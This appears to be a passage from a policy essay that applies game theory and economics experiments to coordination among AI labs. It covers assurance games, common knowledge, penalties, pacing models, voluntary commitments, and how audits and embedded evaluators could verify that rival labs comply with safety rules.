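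The assurance table meets this condition because lab A gains from persuading lab B to hold back, whatever A itself plans to do. If B switches from racing to care, A gains 10 points if it is careful and 4 if it races. Almost any realistic table would have the same feature, since a racing lab does better with a clear lead than in a close contest.

The logic is sound, but people often heed promises anyway. In the main part of Charness's experiment, one player in each pair wrote down what they intended to do, and then both chose. In the version with the two-thirds threshold, both players cooperated in 84 percent of pairings, compared with 21 percent without messages.

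Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found much weaker effects when both players sent messages. The table shows how often players cooperated in the two studies.

| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation without messages | Cooperation with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness, easiest version | 67% | 40% | 90% |
| Charness, riskiest version | 88% | 29% | 91% |
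| Clark and colleagues | 88% | 19% | 42% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | No level is enough | Not tested | 10% |

Clark and colleagues also ran a game in which the safe option paid the same whatever the other player did, so nobody who chose it had a motive to mislead. After both players announced that they would cooperate, they did so 96 percent of the time in that game, but only 50 percent in the game that met Aumann's condition. This difference is fairly strong support for Aumann. It is unclear why Charness's players believed each other so much more, but the threshold can't explain it, because his riskiest version had the same one.

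The order of events also seems to matter. The economist Joseph Farrell had suggested that Aumann's argument is compelling if a player chooses an action before sending the message. When Charness made senders commit to an action before writing, the results were closer to Aumann's prediction and not dramatically different from those without messages. A chief executive who promises restraint after the lab has bought its chips and scheduled its next training run is in much the same position as those senders. The sums at stake are also far larger than the ten dollars or so the students took home.

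So a promise between labs is worth something, probably more than strict theory allows, and least when a lab has already made its plans.

### What publication adds

Chwe argues in *Rational Ritual* (2001) that public ceremonies help people coordinate because they create common knowledge, which private information can't replace, however accurate it is. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of a prominent advertisement for a new technology standard. Nobody wants to adopt a standard alone, but each person who sees the advertisement knows that other viewers have heard of the standard too.

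A published law can work the same way. Every frontier lab has lawyers who read it, and every lab knows that the others do too, so the law easily meets Lewis's first two conditions. A private call between two chief executives may meet them for the people on the call, but it leaves out the other labs and perhaps the two companies' own boards.

Lewis's third condition is harder to meet, because the public event has to give everyone reason to believe that the labs will be careful. The text of a law makes it common knowledge what the labs must do, but making it common knowledge that they will do it takes checks and penalties that the labs expect to work. A joint public pledge is as public as a law, but it doesn't meet the third condition for Aumann's reason, since a lab that planned to race would gladly sign it. The main advantage of a law over a pledge is therefore that it can give labs a reason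 to be careful that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. Because the law is public, each lab can count on the others having noticed that reason.

The best-known experimental evidence for the value of publicity comes from the psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker (2014), who ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played butchers and bakers. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one if the butcher made hot dogs. This was worthwhile only when the price of hot dogs was high enough, and the participants learned about the price in different ways:

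- **Private knowledge.** A messenger told the participant the price, and the participant had no idea whether the partner knew it.
- **Shared knowledge.** The participant also knew that the partner knew the price. In a further version, the participant knew as well that the partner knew this about them.
- **Common knowledge.** A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

Thomas told the Harvard Gazette (*Understanding common knowledge*, 2015) that about 15 percent of people tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, 50 percent when they had shared knowledge and 85 percent when they had common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives similar figures of about 10 percent, just under half and about 90 percent.

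In practice, people don't treat a few levels of shared knowledge as enough, even though few could say what the next level would be. The jump from 50 to 85 percent is the most relevant result for a rule on AI, because it resembles the difference between a lab hearing that its rival knows about an opportunity to hold back and both labs hearing about that opportunity in public.

People cooperated much more often with the loudspeaker than in Charness's silent stag hunts, where the payoffs were also common knowledge. This may be because the loudspeaker in effect invited people to cooperate, whereas neutral instructions about payoffs don't favor any particular choice. If so, a rule that specifies the careful action may help more than a public statement of the risks.

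In *You Better Play 7*, Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013) gave players advice in a weak-link game, where a group's success depends on its least cooperative member. Five labs that must all hold back are in a similar position. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, second-level mutual knowledge sometimes produced coordination more often than common knowledge did. The value of publicity may therefore depend on the details of the game.

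De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people infer deeper levels of belief from a public event. Participants read stories in which two characters witnessed something, such as a car crash, together or separately. When the characters had seen it together, participants were 88 percent confident, on average, that a character knew about the event. They were 76 percent confident about beliefs two levels deeper (beliefs about what the other believed, and so on), and their confidence hardly fell after that, to 74 percent at four levels and 73 percent at six. These are ratings of fictional characters rather than betting odds, but common p-belief requires the same pattern, with confidence that stays above a floor at every level.

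Participants also wrongly judged that endlessly nested beliefs were justified in 23 percent of the cases where one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. Lab executives could make the same mistake and assume they share an understanding when they don't.

### When common knowledge doesn't help or does harm

Common knowledge can't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by racing whatever the others do. In the version Charness ran, players promised to cooperate 79 percent of the time, but only one of 71 such promises led to both players cooperating.

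Knowing each other well can even make cooperation less likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who need each other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, but she knows that her neighbor will have no reason to help her once his own corn is harvested. So she doesn't help, and both lose much of their crop. If she had been less sure that he was purely selfish, she might have helped. Labs that agreed to take turns pausing could fail in the same way.

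In an assurance game, common knowledge can also end restraint. Lewis later regretted the term "common knowledge", because what everyone takes for granted may not be true. One lab might secretly race while the others hold back because they believe a rule is working.

Suppose five labs are each 92 percent sure that any given rival will be careful. Each is then 72 percent sure that all four rivals will be careful, which is above the two-thirds threshold, so none of them races. Then an inspector publishes proof that one of them has been racing. If being careful is worthwhile only when everyone is careful, the other four now race as well, and each knows that the others have read the same report. If the proof had leaked to only one lab, that lab would have raced, but the remaining three might have stayed careful for some time. De Freitas and colleagues mention bank runs and panic buying as other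 cases where reasoning about shared knowledge can produce bad outcomes.

A regulator would do better to stop a violator quickly and announce the violation and the stop together, so that the other labs learn at the same time that a rival was racing and that it has stopped. If the regulator hid the violation, careful labs would keep losing ground to the violator, and they would trust every later report less if they found out.

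## Binding every developer at once

In 1969, soon after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, Newsweek reported on why professional players wouldn't choose to wear helmets. One player said it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". If the league made helmets compulsory, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) starts from this report to study either-or choices that affect other people.

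Many hockey players believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) explains that a bareheaded player may see and hear a little better, but this advantage disappears once everyone skates bareheaded, and all the players are then at greater risk. It adds that players almost always favor a helmet rule when they vote in secret, but it cites no particular ballot, so the evidence for this claim is weak.

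Players also went without helmets out of vanity and fear of ridicule. Schelling pointed out that a rule can remove these motives too, because nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet that the league requires. Something similar may be true of AI labs. Investors could take one lab's slowdown as a sign that it had run out of ideas, but they would have no reason to think so if every lab had to slow down.

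### Binding alone, on condition, or together

A commitment is a step that removes one's option to act otherwise later, or attaches a penalty to it. After Green's injury, another player, Don Awrey, announced that he would start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said. Schelling noted that Boston television viewers could see him playing without one. Awrey had made a promise he could break without penalty.

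Under unilateral binding, one lab commits to being careful whatever its rivals do. In the assurance game, this can be enough to make the others careful. If lab A has visibly given up the option to race, lab B gets 10 by being careful and 8 by racing, so B is careful too. One such commitment could also work in the earlier example of five labs, each 90 percent sure that any given rival will be careful. Each of the other four labs would then have only three uncertain rivals, and the chance that all three are careful is 73 percent, above the two-thirds a lab needs to choose care itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, B would respond to A's commitment by racing, which leaves B with 12 and A with 0. One lab's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule in Gan's model.

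Under conditional binding, a lab commits to being careful only if its rivals are careful. This can work even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A commits to copying whatever B does. B then gets 10 by being careful or 4 by racing, so it chooses to be careful. But A has to see B's choice in time to copy it, and something has to enforce A's commitment, since A would get 12 by racing once B had committed to being careful.

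Leaders of two labs have said they would like such an arrangement. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that Hassabis, when asked at Davos whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, replied "I think so". Amodei said that he would also prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Both expressed conditional preferences but have not yet made conditional commitments, and no lab has to keep any promise if each waits for the others to go first.

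Mutual binding solves this by committing every competitor at once, so none is restrained alone. A law would bind them this way, as would a contract that takes effect only when the last lab signs. Schelling distinguished two kinds of situation. In the first, the better outcome enforces itself once people expect it. In the second, it needs coercion, an enforceable contract, a central decision or a way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's. The assurance game is of the first kind and the prisoner's dilemma is of the second.

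The number of competitors that must join depends on the problem. Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else does. A few shipowners can share the cost of a lighthouse and still gain, however many others use the light for free. Whalers who ration their catch may gain nothing if enough other ships hunt without limit. In the five-lab example, a careful lab gets 0 if even one rival races, so k is 5. If careful labs still gained when one rival raced, k would be 4.

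Schelling also warned that a group's success in disciplining itself can be bad for everyone else, as when conspirators organize a monopoly. The labs therefore have reason to want an arrangement that would help them, but that benefit is not enough on its own to justify the public granting it.

### What a penalty has to be worth

A law will usually bind labs by attaching an expected penalty to racing. This penalty, e, is the chance of detection times the fine. If regulators catch 40 percent of racers and fine each of them 5 points, e is 2.

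In the prisoner's dilemma, the penalty lowers the lone racer's payoff to 12 − e and the payoff from mutual racing to 4 − e. The first section worked through a penalty of 3, and the general result is:

- If e is below 2, racing alone pays more than mutual care, so racing remains the best choice whatever the rival does.
- If e is between 2 and 4, each lab does best by doing what its rival does. The game has become an assurance game, and care pays if the lab's confidence in its rival is above (4 − e)/2.
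- If e is above 4, care is the best choice whatever the rival does.

In the original assurance game, the lone racer's payoff is 8 instead of 12, and the required confidence is (4 − e)/6. The table shows both games.

| Expected penalty, e | Fine at 40 percent detection | Confidence needed in the prisoner's dilemma | Confidence needed in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No level is enough | 67% |
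| 1 | 2.5 | No level is enough | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | No level is enough | 33% |
| 3 | 7.5 | 50% | 17% |
| 3.5 | 8.75 | 25% | 8% |
| Just above 4 | Just above 10 | None | None |

Enforcement and common knowledge can therefore partly replace each other. With an expected penalty of 2 in the assurance game, a lab needs to be only one-third sure of its rival. With five labs, each would need to be 76 percent sure of each rival, instead of 90.4 percent. The penalty would also solve the problem in the previous section's e-mail exchange, where 99 confirmations weren't enough. A lab waiting for a reply there was just under half sure of its rival, which is more than the one-third it would now need.

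Penalties and common knowledge can fully replace each other only in some cases. If the penalty is above 4, a lab's beliefs about its rivals don't matter, and it needs to know only what would happen to itself. Common knowledge can be enough on its own in the assurance game, but in the prisoner's dilemma it doesn't help until the expected penalty exceeds 2. A government that doesn't know which game the labs are in would do well to aim for a penalty above 2 and make the rule and its enforcement as public as it can.

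These figures assume that regulators would still impose the fine if the whole industry were racing. They might not, for fear of ruining every leading AI company in the country. If labs expect to be fined only when they race alone, the confidence needed in the prisoner's dilemma is 4/(2 + e) for any e above 2, or 80 percent when e is 3 and 33 percent when e is 10. No fine, however large, would then make care the best choice against a rival that is sure to race. A regulator that can't credibly punish everyone still depends on the labs' confidence in one another.

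Fines also have a ceiling, because a company can't lose more than it has. If the largest fine a lab could pay were worth 8 points, regulators would have to catch more than 25 percent of racers to raise the expected penalty above 2 points, and more than 50 percent to raise it above 4. Once fines reach this ceiling, only better detection can raise the expected penalty.

The timing of the penalty also matters, because liability law makes a company pay after it has caused harm, which is little use if the harm is the end of civilization. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concedes that nobody could enforce liability after an existential disaster, but maintains that its deterrent effect "remains intact". That is hard to accept, since a lab has no reason to fear a lawsuit if no court will exist to hear it. Liability can still deter disasters small enough for courts and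 companies to survive. To deter larger ones, the law has to penalize racing itself, before any harm occurs.

### Whether competitors would vote for the rule

People sometimes oppose a rule that would help them, although the hockey player thought nobody would mind a helmet rule. In *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2017), students played a prisoner's dilemma for a few rounds and then voted on a tax. The tax lowered every payoff, but it lowered the payoffs from defecting so much that cooperation became the dominant strategy. Students cooperated more and earned more under the tax, yet a majority voted against it.

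With an expected penalty of 5 points, both racing labs would switch to care, and their payoffs would rise from 4 points each to 10. A lab that assumes everybody would carry on as before could mistakenly expect its payoff to fall from 4 points to −1.

The students who most underestimated how much other people would change their behavior voted for the untaxed game. To test whether this belief caused the vote, the researchers randomly shifted some students' expectations of others, and the votes shifted too. Nearly a third of the students also seem to have missed that their own behavior would change. Support for the untaxed game fell as students gained experience with both games.

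An earlier experiment, reported in *Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010), found a milder version of the same reluctance. Subjects playing a prisoner's dilemma could vote for a fine on any player who defected while the other cooperated. The fine would have created a cooperative equilibrium alongside the uncooperative one, but 46 percent of the subjects preferred to go without it. That preference isn't clearly a mistake, because the fine makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it. The experiment also found that a policy increased cooperation more when the subjects had chosen it themselves than when the experimenters imposed it. The software sometimes overrode the vote at random, to separate the effect of choosing a policy from the character of the people who chose it.

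Labs have far more time and expertise than students in an experiment, so they should be better at predicting how a rule would change their rivals' behavior. But a lab's opposition to a rule is still weak evidence that the rule would leave it worse off. The 2010 result also gives governments a practical reason to let labs help choose the rule, besides the labs' knowledge of the technology.

### How labs might pace themselves

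A law is unnecessary if labs would hold back anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh worked out when two profit-seeking firms would do so. In their model, the safety threshold is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a steady fraction, g, of the top speed of development. Both firms are in danger whenever the leader is above the threshold, even if the leader pauses, because its existing systems are still too capable.

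Suppose, for illustration, that a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits by 40 percent a year, its rival's lowers them by 20 percent, and safety advances at half the top speed of development. Two firms start level at the threshold. If both pace by moving at half speed, their profits grow by 10 percent a year without danger. If both race at full speed, their profits grow by 20 percent a year, but a disaster could end everything.

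Racing together therefore adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both firms prefer to race if the rate of disaster is below 10 percent a year. This threshold is the lower cutoff from the first section, (1 − g)(α − β), where α is 40 percent and β is 20 percent.

The upper cutoff applies to a firm with a slight lead over a rival determined to race. By slowing to the pace of safety, the leader avoids the danger until its rival catches up, but it gives up half of its 40 percent growth. It still loses 20 percent to its rival's progress, because the rival races regardless. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the rate of disaster is above 20 percent a year, or above (1 − g)α in general.

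Between 10 and 20 percent, both firms would rather pace together than race together, but neither gains by pacing if the other is committed to racing. A payoff of 5 in the table means the firm's future profits, discounted at 30 percent a year, are worth five years of its current profit.

| Rate of disaster above the threshold | Payoff if both pace | Payoff if both race | Which patterns are equilibria |
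|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 15% a year | 5.0 | 4.0 | Racing and pacing |
| 25% a year | 5.0 | 2.9 | Pacing only |

The example treats the danger as constant whenever capability is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh also let the danger grow with the gap. They then summarize it with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the firms.

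The racing strategy is simply to develop at top speed whatever happens. The pacing strategy has more parts:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- A firm that is ahead may race for a while to keep its lead, and then waits for its rival or the safety threshold to catch up.
- Two level firms race while they are below the threshold, and move at its pace once they reach it.
- If two level firms are already slightly above the threshold, they pause until safety catches up. If they are far above it, they race.

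With a 15 percent rate of disaster, the firms in the example would wait at most about a year for safety to catch up. If they are ahead of safety by more than about half a year of full-speed progress, the danger and lost growth during the wait outweigh what they would gain by pacing development afterwards. They would then have no selfish reason to want a slowdown, by law or otherwise. Anyone who thinks safety research is already years behind should therefore expect the labs to have less selfish reason to support one.

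In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as the other has always paced, and races forever after any departure. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat works exactly when each firm prefers permanent pacing to permanent racing, provided the danger never exceeds the upper cutoff. A law is therefore not strictly necessary in this range, but without one, a single false report of cheating could set off the threatened race and end in disaster.

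A leading firm may also lose little by trying to lead by example. In one of their examples, close to the upper cutoff, the leader slows down until its racing rival has caught up, then resumes racing, and loses only 1.5 percent of its expected profits. A small chance that the rival would slow down too could justify the attempt.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If safety advanced at three-quarters of top speed instead of half, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 5 and 10 percent, and two firms facing a 15 percent rate of disaster would pace without any threat. Funding safety research can therefore partly replace a penalty. But when the danger grows in proportion to the gap, a racing equilibrium can survive even if safety advances almost as fast as capability.

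*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a simpler model, in which a country that races has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, so W measures the advantage of winning. If two evenly matched countries both observe a moratorium, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that breaks it can expect at most 0.85, even if racing guarantees victory. If W is below 0.3, neither gains by breaking the moratorium, although each may still want to race if the other does. This is another assurance game, in which the countries would need inspectors more than penalties.

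The case for a law looks weaker in both models than in the prisoner's dilemma, but both assume that the rivals agree about the danger. Suppose one firm in the table puts the rate of disaster at 15 percent a year and the other at 5 percent. The less worried firm values mutual racing at 6.7 and mutual pacing at 5, so it races, and the threat of a race doesn't deter it. A penalty worth a quarter of its expected payoff from racing would make the two outcomes equally valuable to it. Honest disagreement about the danger is probably the best reason to want enforcement, even if labs would otherwise hold back out of self-interest.

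### When rivals can't see the newest models

Fudenberg and Koh's main results assume that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. Real labs use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag during which a new model stays hidden, earns no money and causes no danger. A firm that secretly speeds up during the lag keeps the lead it builds, even if its rival races after finding out.

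How long a lag the firms can tolerate depends heavily on the danger. With the numbers above and a 15 percent rate of disaster, pacing survives a lag of up to about three years. At 11 percent, just above the lower cutoff, the limit is about six months. Whether a lag of a few months would undermine pacing could therefore depend on a rate that nobody knows well. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium. The paper uses a less demanding definition of equilibrium for this part, which may be why racing reappears. It suggests that an embedded evaluator, an independent assessor with continuing access inside a developer, could shorten or remove the lag.

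However, learning sooner that a rival has stopped doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study firms that cannot restart once they stop, and whose rivals learn of the stop after a random delay. If the delay is too long, both firms may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They then suppose each firm fears that its rival would never stop. With low trust, every equilibrium is a permanent race. With intermediate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two reasonable firms are very unlikely to race forever.

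In one plotted example, each firm thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. Both can still agree to stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.56 and 2.3 units, the agreement fails because each firm would rather keep racing briefly to see whether the other has really stopped. Below about 0.56 units, stopping becomes possible again because a firm that stops first can expect a reasonable rival to follow quickly.

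A penalty that begins on a fixed date would discourage this kind of waiting, since a firm that kept racing while it checked on its rival would be penalized. Monitoring therefore works better here with enforcement than alone, although the two were partial substitutes in the simple games above.

### Promises that labs may decline to make

A government could also enforce promises without requiring anyone to make them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares this approach with a penalty on all unsafe development. In its model, two teams race for a large prize, and a team that skips precautions moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. A population of 100 players tries different strategies and tends to copy the successful ones.

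When unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the model has three zones. Below a 33 percent risk of a setback, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones. Between 33 and 78 percent, both teams would do better if both were safe, but they drift towards unsafe development, so this is the only zone that needs a remedy. Above 78 percent, teams choose safety without intervention.

An effective punishment for all unsafe work that is easy to impose also suppresses such work in much of the low-risk zone, where the teams would gain by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only in the middle zone, but that requires knowing the risk in advance. They note that the effects of a new technology are hard to predict before people use it widely, and by then the technology is hard to control.

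In their alternative, teams may promise each other to develop safely. The other team or an institution punishes only those that break the promise, by slowing them down. A team that openly declines to promise can work unsafely without being punished. In the low-risk zone, these open risk-takers came to dominate. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most successful players kept their promises and punished those who broke theirs. Unsafe development became less common there than under punishment without promises, especially if punishing also hurt the team that did it.

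A team gains little by refusing to promise, because teams that promise are careful only with others that also promise and race against everyone else. The scheme is a form of conditional binding, with enforcement to make sure teams keep their promises.

This is a clever way around a regulator's ignorance, and it suits two rivals well, but it is less convincing for the frontier labs. If four of five labs promise and the fifth declines, the four must either race too or fall behind, and a two-team model does not show which they should choose. Han and colleagues expect broadly the same results with more players, but they left promises among larger groups for future work.

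A more serious problem is that a setback in the model hurts only the team that took the risk, so "over-regulation" means only that teams lose money they would have liked to gamble for. If a failure could also harm the public or rival labs, a risk worth taking for the teams might be far too high for everyone else, and a lab's honest refusal to promise would protect nobody. The scheme seems best for precautions whose failure would mainly hurt the company itself.

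Han and colleagues' comparison with vaccines suggests that requiring a licence before release would be a stronger remedy. A vaccine developer can't profit from winning until the authorities approve its product, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually release its system without approval. A licence requirement would reduce the advantage of speed without anyone having to catch and fine developers after they have raced.

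### A rule that gets the pace wrong

If a common rule is mistaken, every lab has to follow it. Fudenberg and Koh's model can show how large the resulting loss might be. For example, a regulator could fix one speed for the two firms facing a 15 percent rate of disaster, with safety advancing at half of top speed.

| Speed the rule allows | Payoff to each firm | Chance of disaster within five years |
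|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3.3 | 0% |
| 25% of top speed | 4.0 | 0% |
| 50%, the pace of safety | 5.0 | 0% |
| 75% | 3.3 | 53% |
| No limit | 4.0 | 53% |

A rule that is twice as strict as necessary leaves the firms no better off than a race, and a full stop leaves them worse off. They would have good reason to oppose either. The rule that allows 75 percent is the worst of both, since the firms grow more slowly and run the same danger as before. (This depends on the danger being the same however small the gap. If it grew with the gap, moving at 75 percent would be safer than racing.)

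Excessive speed is far worse for the public than excessive caution, because it brings an even chance of disaster, while caution delays any benefits from the technology. That favors erring on the slow side, but only up to a point, because a rule that leaves labs worse off than they would be in a race will lose their support and need harsher enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, each point of payoff that a rule needlessly takes from careful labs raises both critical penalties by 1 point. At 40 percent detection, that adds 2.5 points to the fine.

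Schelling noticed a milder version of this problem with whaling quotas. If a quota is too strict, whalers as a group can do better when some of them ignore it. A sensible quota works best when everybody obeys it. The same test could apply to AI rules, and a requirement that labs could safely break now and then is probably badly drafted.

Uniform methods carry a further risk, because a flawed test can fail at every lab at once. Suppose five labs each choose their own safety test, and each test has an independent 20 percent chance of missing a fatal flaw. The chance that at least one fails is 67 percent. If the law requires one test with the same failure rate, the chance of any failure falls to 20 percent, but a failure would affect all five labs. The common test is safer if one failure would be a catastrophe for everyone, while variety is more attractive if failures are survivable, because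 labs can compare results and learn which test works. Requiring a minimum standard while leaving labs free to add their own tests would keep some of both advantages.

A good rule can also go out of date. If safety research in the example speeds up to 75 percent of top speed and the rule still allows only 50, each firm gets 5.0 when it could safely have 6.7. If safety research slows to 25 percent and the rule doesn't change, firms can obey the law and still move dangerously fast. Regulators therefore need the power to change the pace, but labs that expect frequent or arbitrary changes will be less sure of what their rivals will have to do next year. A law that fixed the method for setting the pace would help labs predict the changes. Someone would still have to measure the progress of safety research and of each lab.

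## How developers could know that rivals comply

A careful lab loses ground if a rival secretly breaks a common rule, so each lab needs some way to find out whether the others are following it. Four things have to happen before a rule can change what one lab believes about another:

1. The rule sets a duty that is definite enough to break.
2. Somebody who can see inside the lab checks whether it is doing its duty.
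3. The checker reaches a finding that the lab can't dictate.
4. The finding reaches every rival in a form they have reason to believe, and each knows that the others have it too.

If any step fails, developers cannot be sure that their rivals comply. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which covers rules between states, similarly concludes that a verification system is only as robust as its weakest part.

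At present, the main obstacle to verifying compliance may be that the duties themselves are too vague. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Almost any auditor could check whether a lab had met a duty to test each model for 30 days before release, but none could establish that it had broken a duty to "manage risk responsibly".

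### Conduct and capability

A check can reveal whether a lab is following the rule (its conduct) or how advanced its AI systems are (its capability). This difference helps explain why information is dangerous in some models from earlier sections and secrecy is dangerous in others.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams have no rule to break, so they can learn only about each other's capability, which makes openness risky. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms are trying to keep to a common pace. Each firm watches its rival's capability mainly to judge whether the rival is keeping to that pace, so secrecy is dangerous.

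An inspector could confirm that labs comply without revealing how much computing power each one uses. Suppose a rule limits training runs to 100 units of computing power, and lab A uses 60 while lab B uses 95. If the inspector publishes both figures, A learns that it is well behind and has a reason to hurry. If the inspector announces only that both labs are under the limit, each learns little more than that the other is complying.

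This works well for duties to test models, monitor them or protect them from theft. It works less well for limits on capability itself, because a finding that a lab has reached the limit also reveals how advanced the lab is.

### What labs publish about themselves

A safety framework is a company's published account of the tests and safeguards it intends to apply. It can set out the company's duties, but the company checks its own compliance, and the wording is often loose. In frameworks quoted by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise outside testing "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises it "when available and feasible". A lab that skipped outside testing could say that it wasn't appropriate or feasible, and no rival could prove otherwise.

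Risk reports contain more detail, but a rival can't always rely on their reasoning. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 report, which concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR (2026) judged the report's evidence inadequate, and noted among other things that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but a rival who read only the report would have had poor grounds for believing it.

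Anthropic's August report raised a subtler problem. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public statement wasn't false, but a rival trying to judge how fast Anthropic was moving would have learned much more from the 1.97 figure.

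Incident reports can make a lab with better monitoring look more dangerous, because a lab can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose two labs each have ten incidents in a year. One monitors its models well and reports eight, while the other notices and reports only two. The first lab then looks four times as dangerous. Incident reports are more useful to rivals if outsiders can confirm them, as with the break-in at Hugging Face, where the victim was another company.

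### An audit that makes mistakes

In an outside audit, someone other than the company checks whether it complies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. So for now, any audit will miss some violations and raise some false alarms.

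An imperfect audit can still change what a rival should do. Suppose lab A is 60 percent sure that lab B is careful. This is below the two-thirds that A needs in the assurance game, so A will race. An auditor then inspects B. If B is racing, the auditor catches it 80 percent of the time. If B is careful, the auditor wrongly reports it as racing 10 percent of the time. In 100 such cases:

- B is careful in 60. The auditor clears it in 54 of them and wrongly accuses it in 6.
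- B is racing in 40. The auditor catches it in 32 of them and wrongly clears it in 8.

The auditor clears B in 62 cases, and B is careful in 54 of those, so a clean report raises A's confidence that B is careful to 87 percent, and A holds back. The auditor accuses B in 38 cases, and B is careful in only 6 of those, so an accusation lowers A's confidence to 16 percent.

The same audit would not be enough for five labs that each need all four rivals to be careful. After four clean reports, a lab could be only 58 percent sure that all its rivals were careful. Even if all five labs were careful, there would also be a 41 percent chance that the auditor falsely accused at least one, which could set off a race among them.

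The auditor could inspect every accused lab a second time and publish an accusation only if the second inspection confirmed it. The table is based on the assumption that errors in the two inspections are independent.

| | One inspection | Second inspection before any accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Racing labs caught | 80% | 64% |
| Careful labs accused | 10% | 1% |
| Confidence in a rival after a clean report | 87% | 80% |
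| Confidence in a rival after an accusation | 16% | 2% |
| Confidence in all four rivals after four clean reports | 58% | 42% |
| Chance of a false accusation among five careful labs | 41% | 5% |

For two labs, the second inspection is clearly worthwhile, because 80 percent confidence is still high enough to justify care. For five labs, the second inspection nearly eliminates false accusations but weakens the assurance from clean reports, which was already too low. With a single inspection and the same rate of false alarms, the auditor would have to catch about 86 percent of labs that race for four clean reports to justify care.

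False alarms also weaken penalties. If the fine is 5 points and there is only one inspection, a racing lab can expect to lose 4 points, and a careful lab 0.5 points to mistaken fines. The fine therefore makes racing only 3.5 points worse relative to care, which is less than the 4 points needed in the prisoner's dilemma to make care the best choice whatever the rival does.

A lab that could veto publication of an audit would presumably suppress any accusation. If A knew that somebody had audited B, it could infer an accusation from the silence. But if there were only a 50 percent chance that anybody had audited B, silence would lower A's confidence that B complies from 60 percent to just 48 percent, compared with 16 percent after a published accusation. Announcing that an audit has begun, before anyone knows the result, would remove much of the advantage of a veto.

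Clean reports also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. If a careful lab had a 5 percent chance each month of starting to race, A's 87 percent confidence would fall to 64 percent after six months. At that rate, a yearly audit would reassure rivals for less than half the year.

### Evaluators inside the labs

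Amodei's September 2026 essay proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have. The team would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing, and pointed to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees.

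Access during development matters because some dangers appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier.

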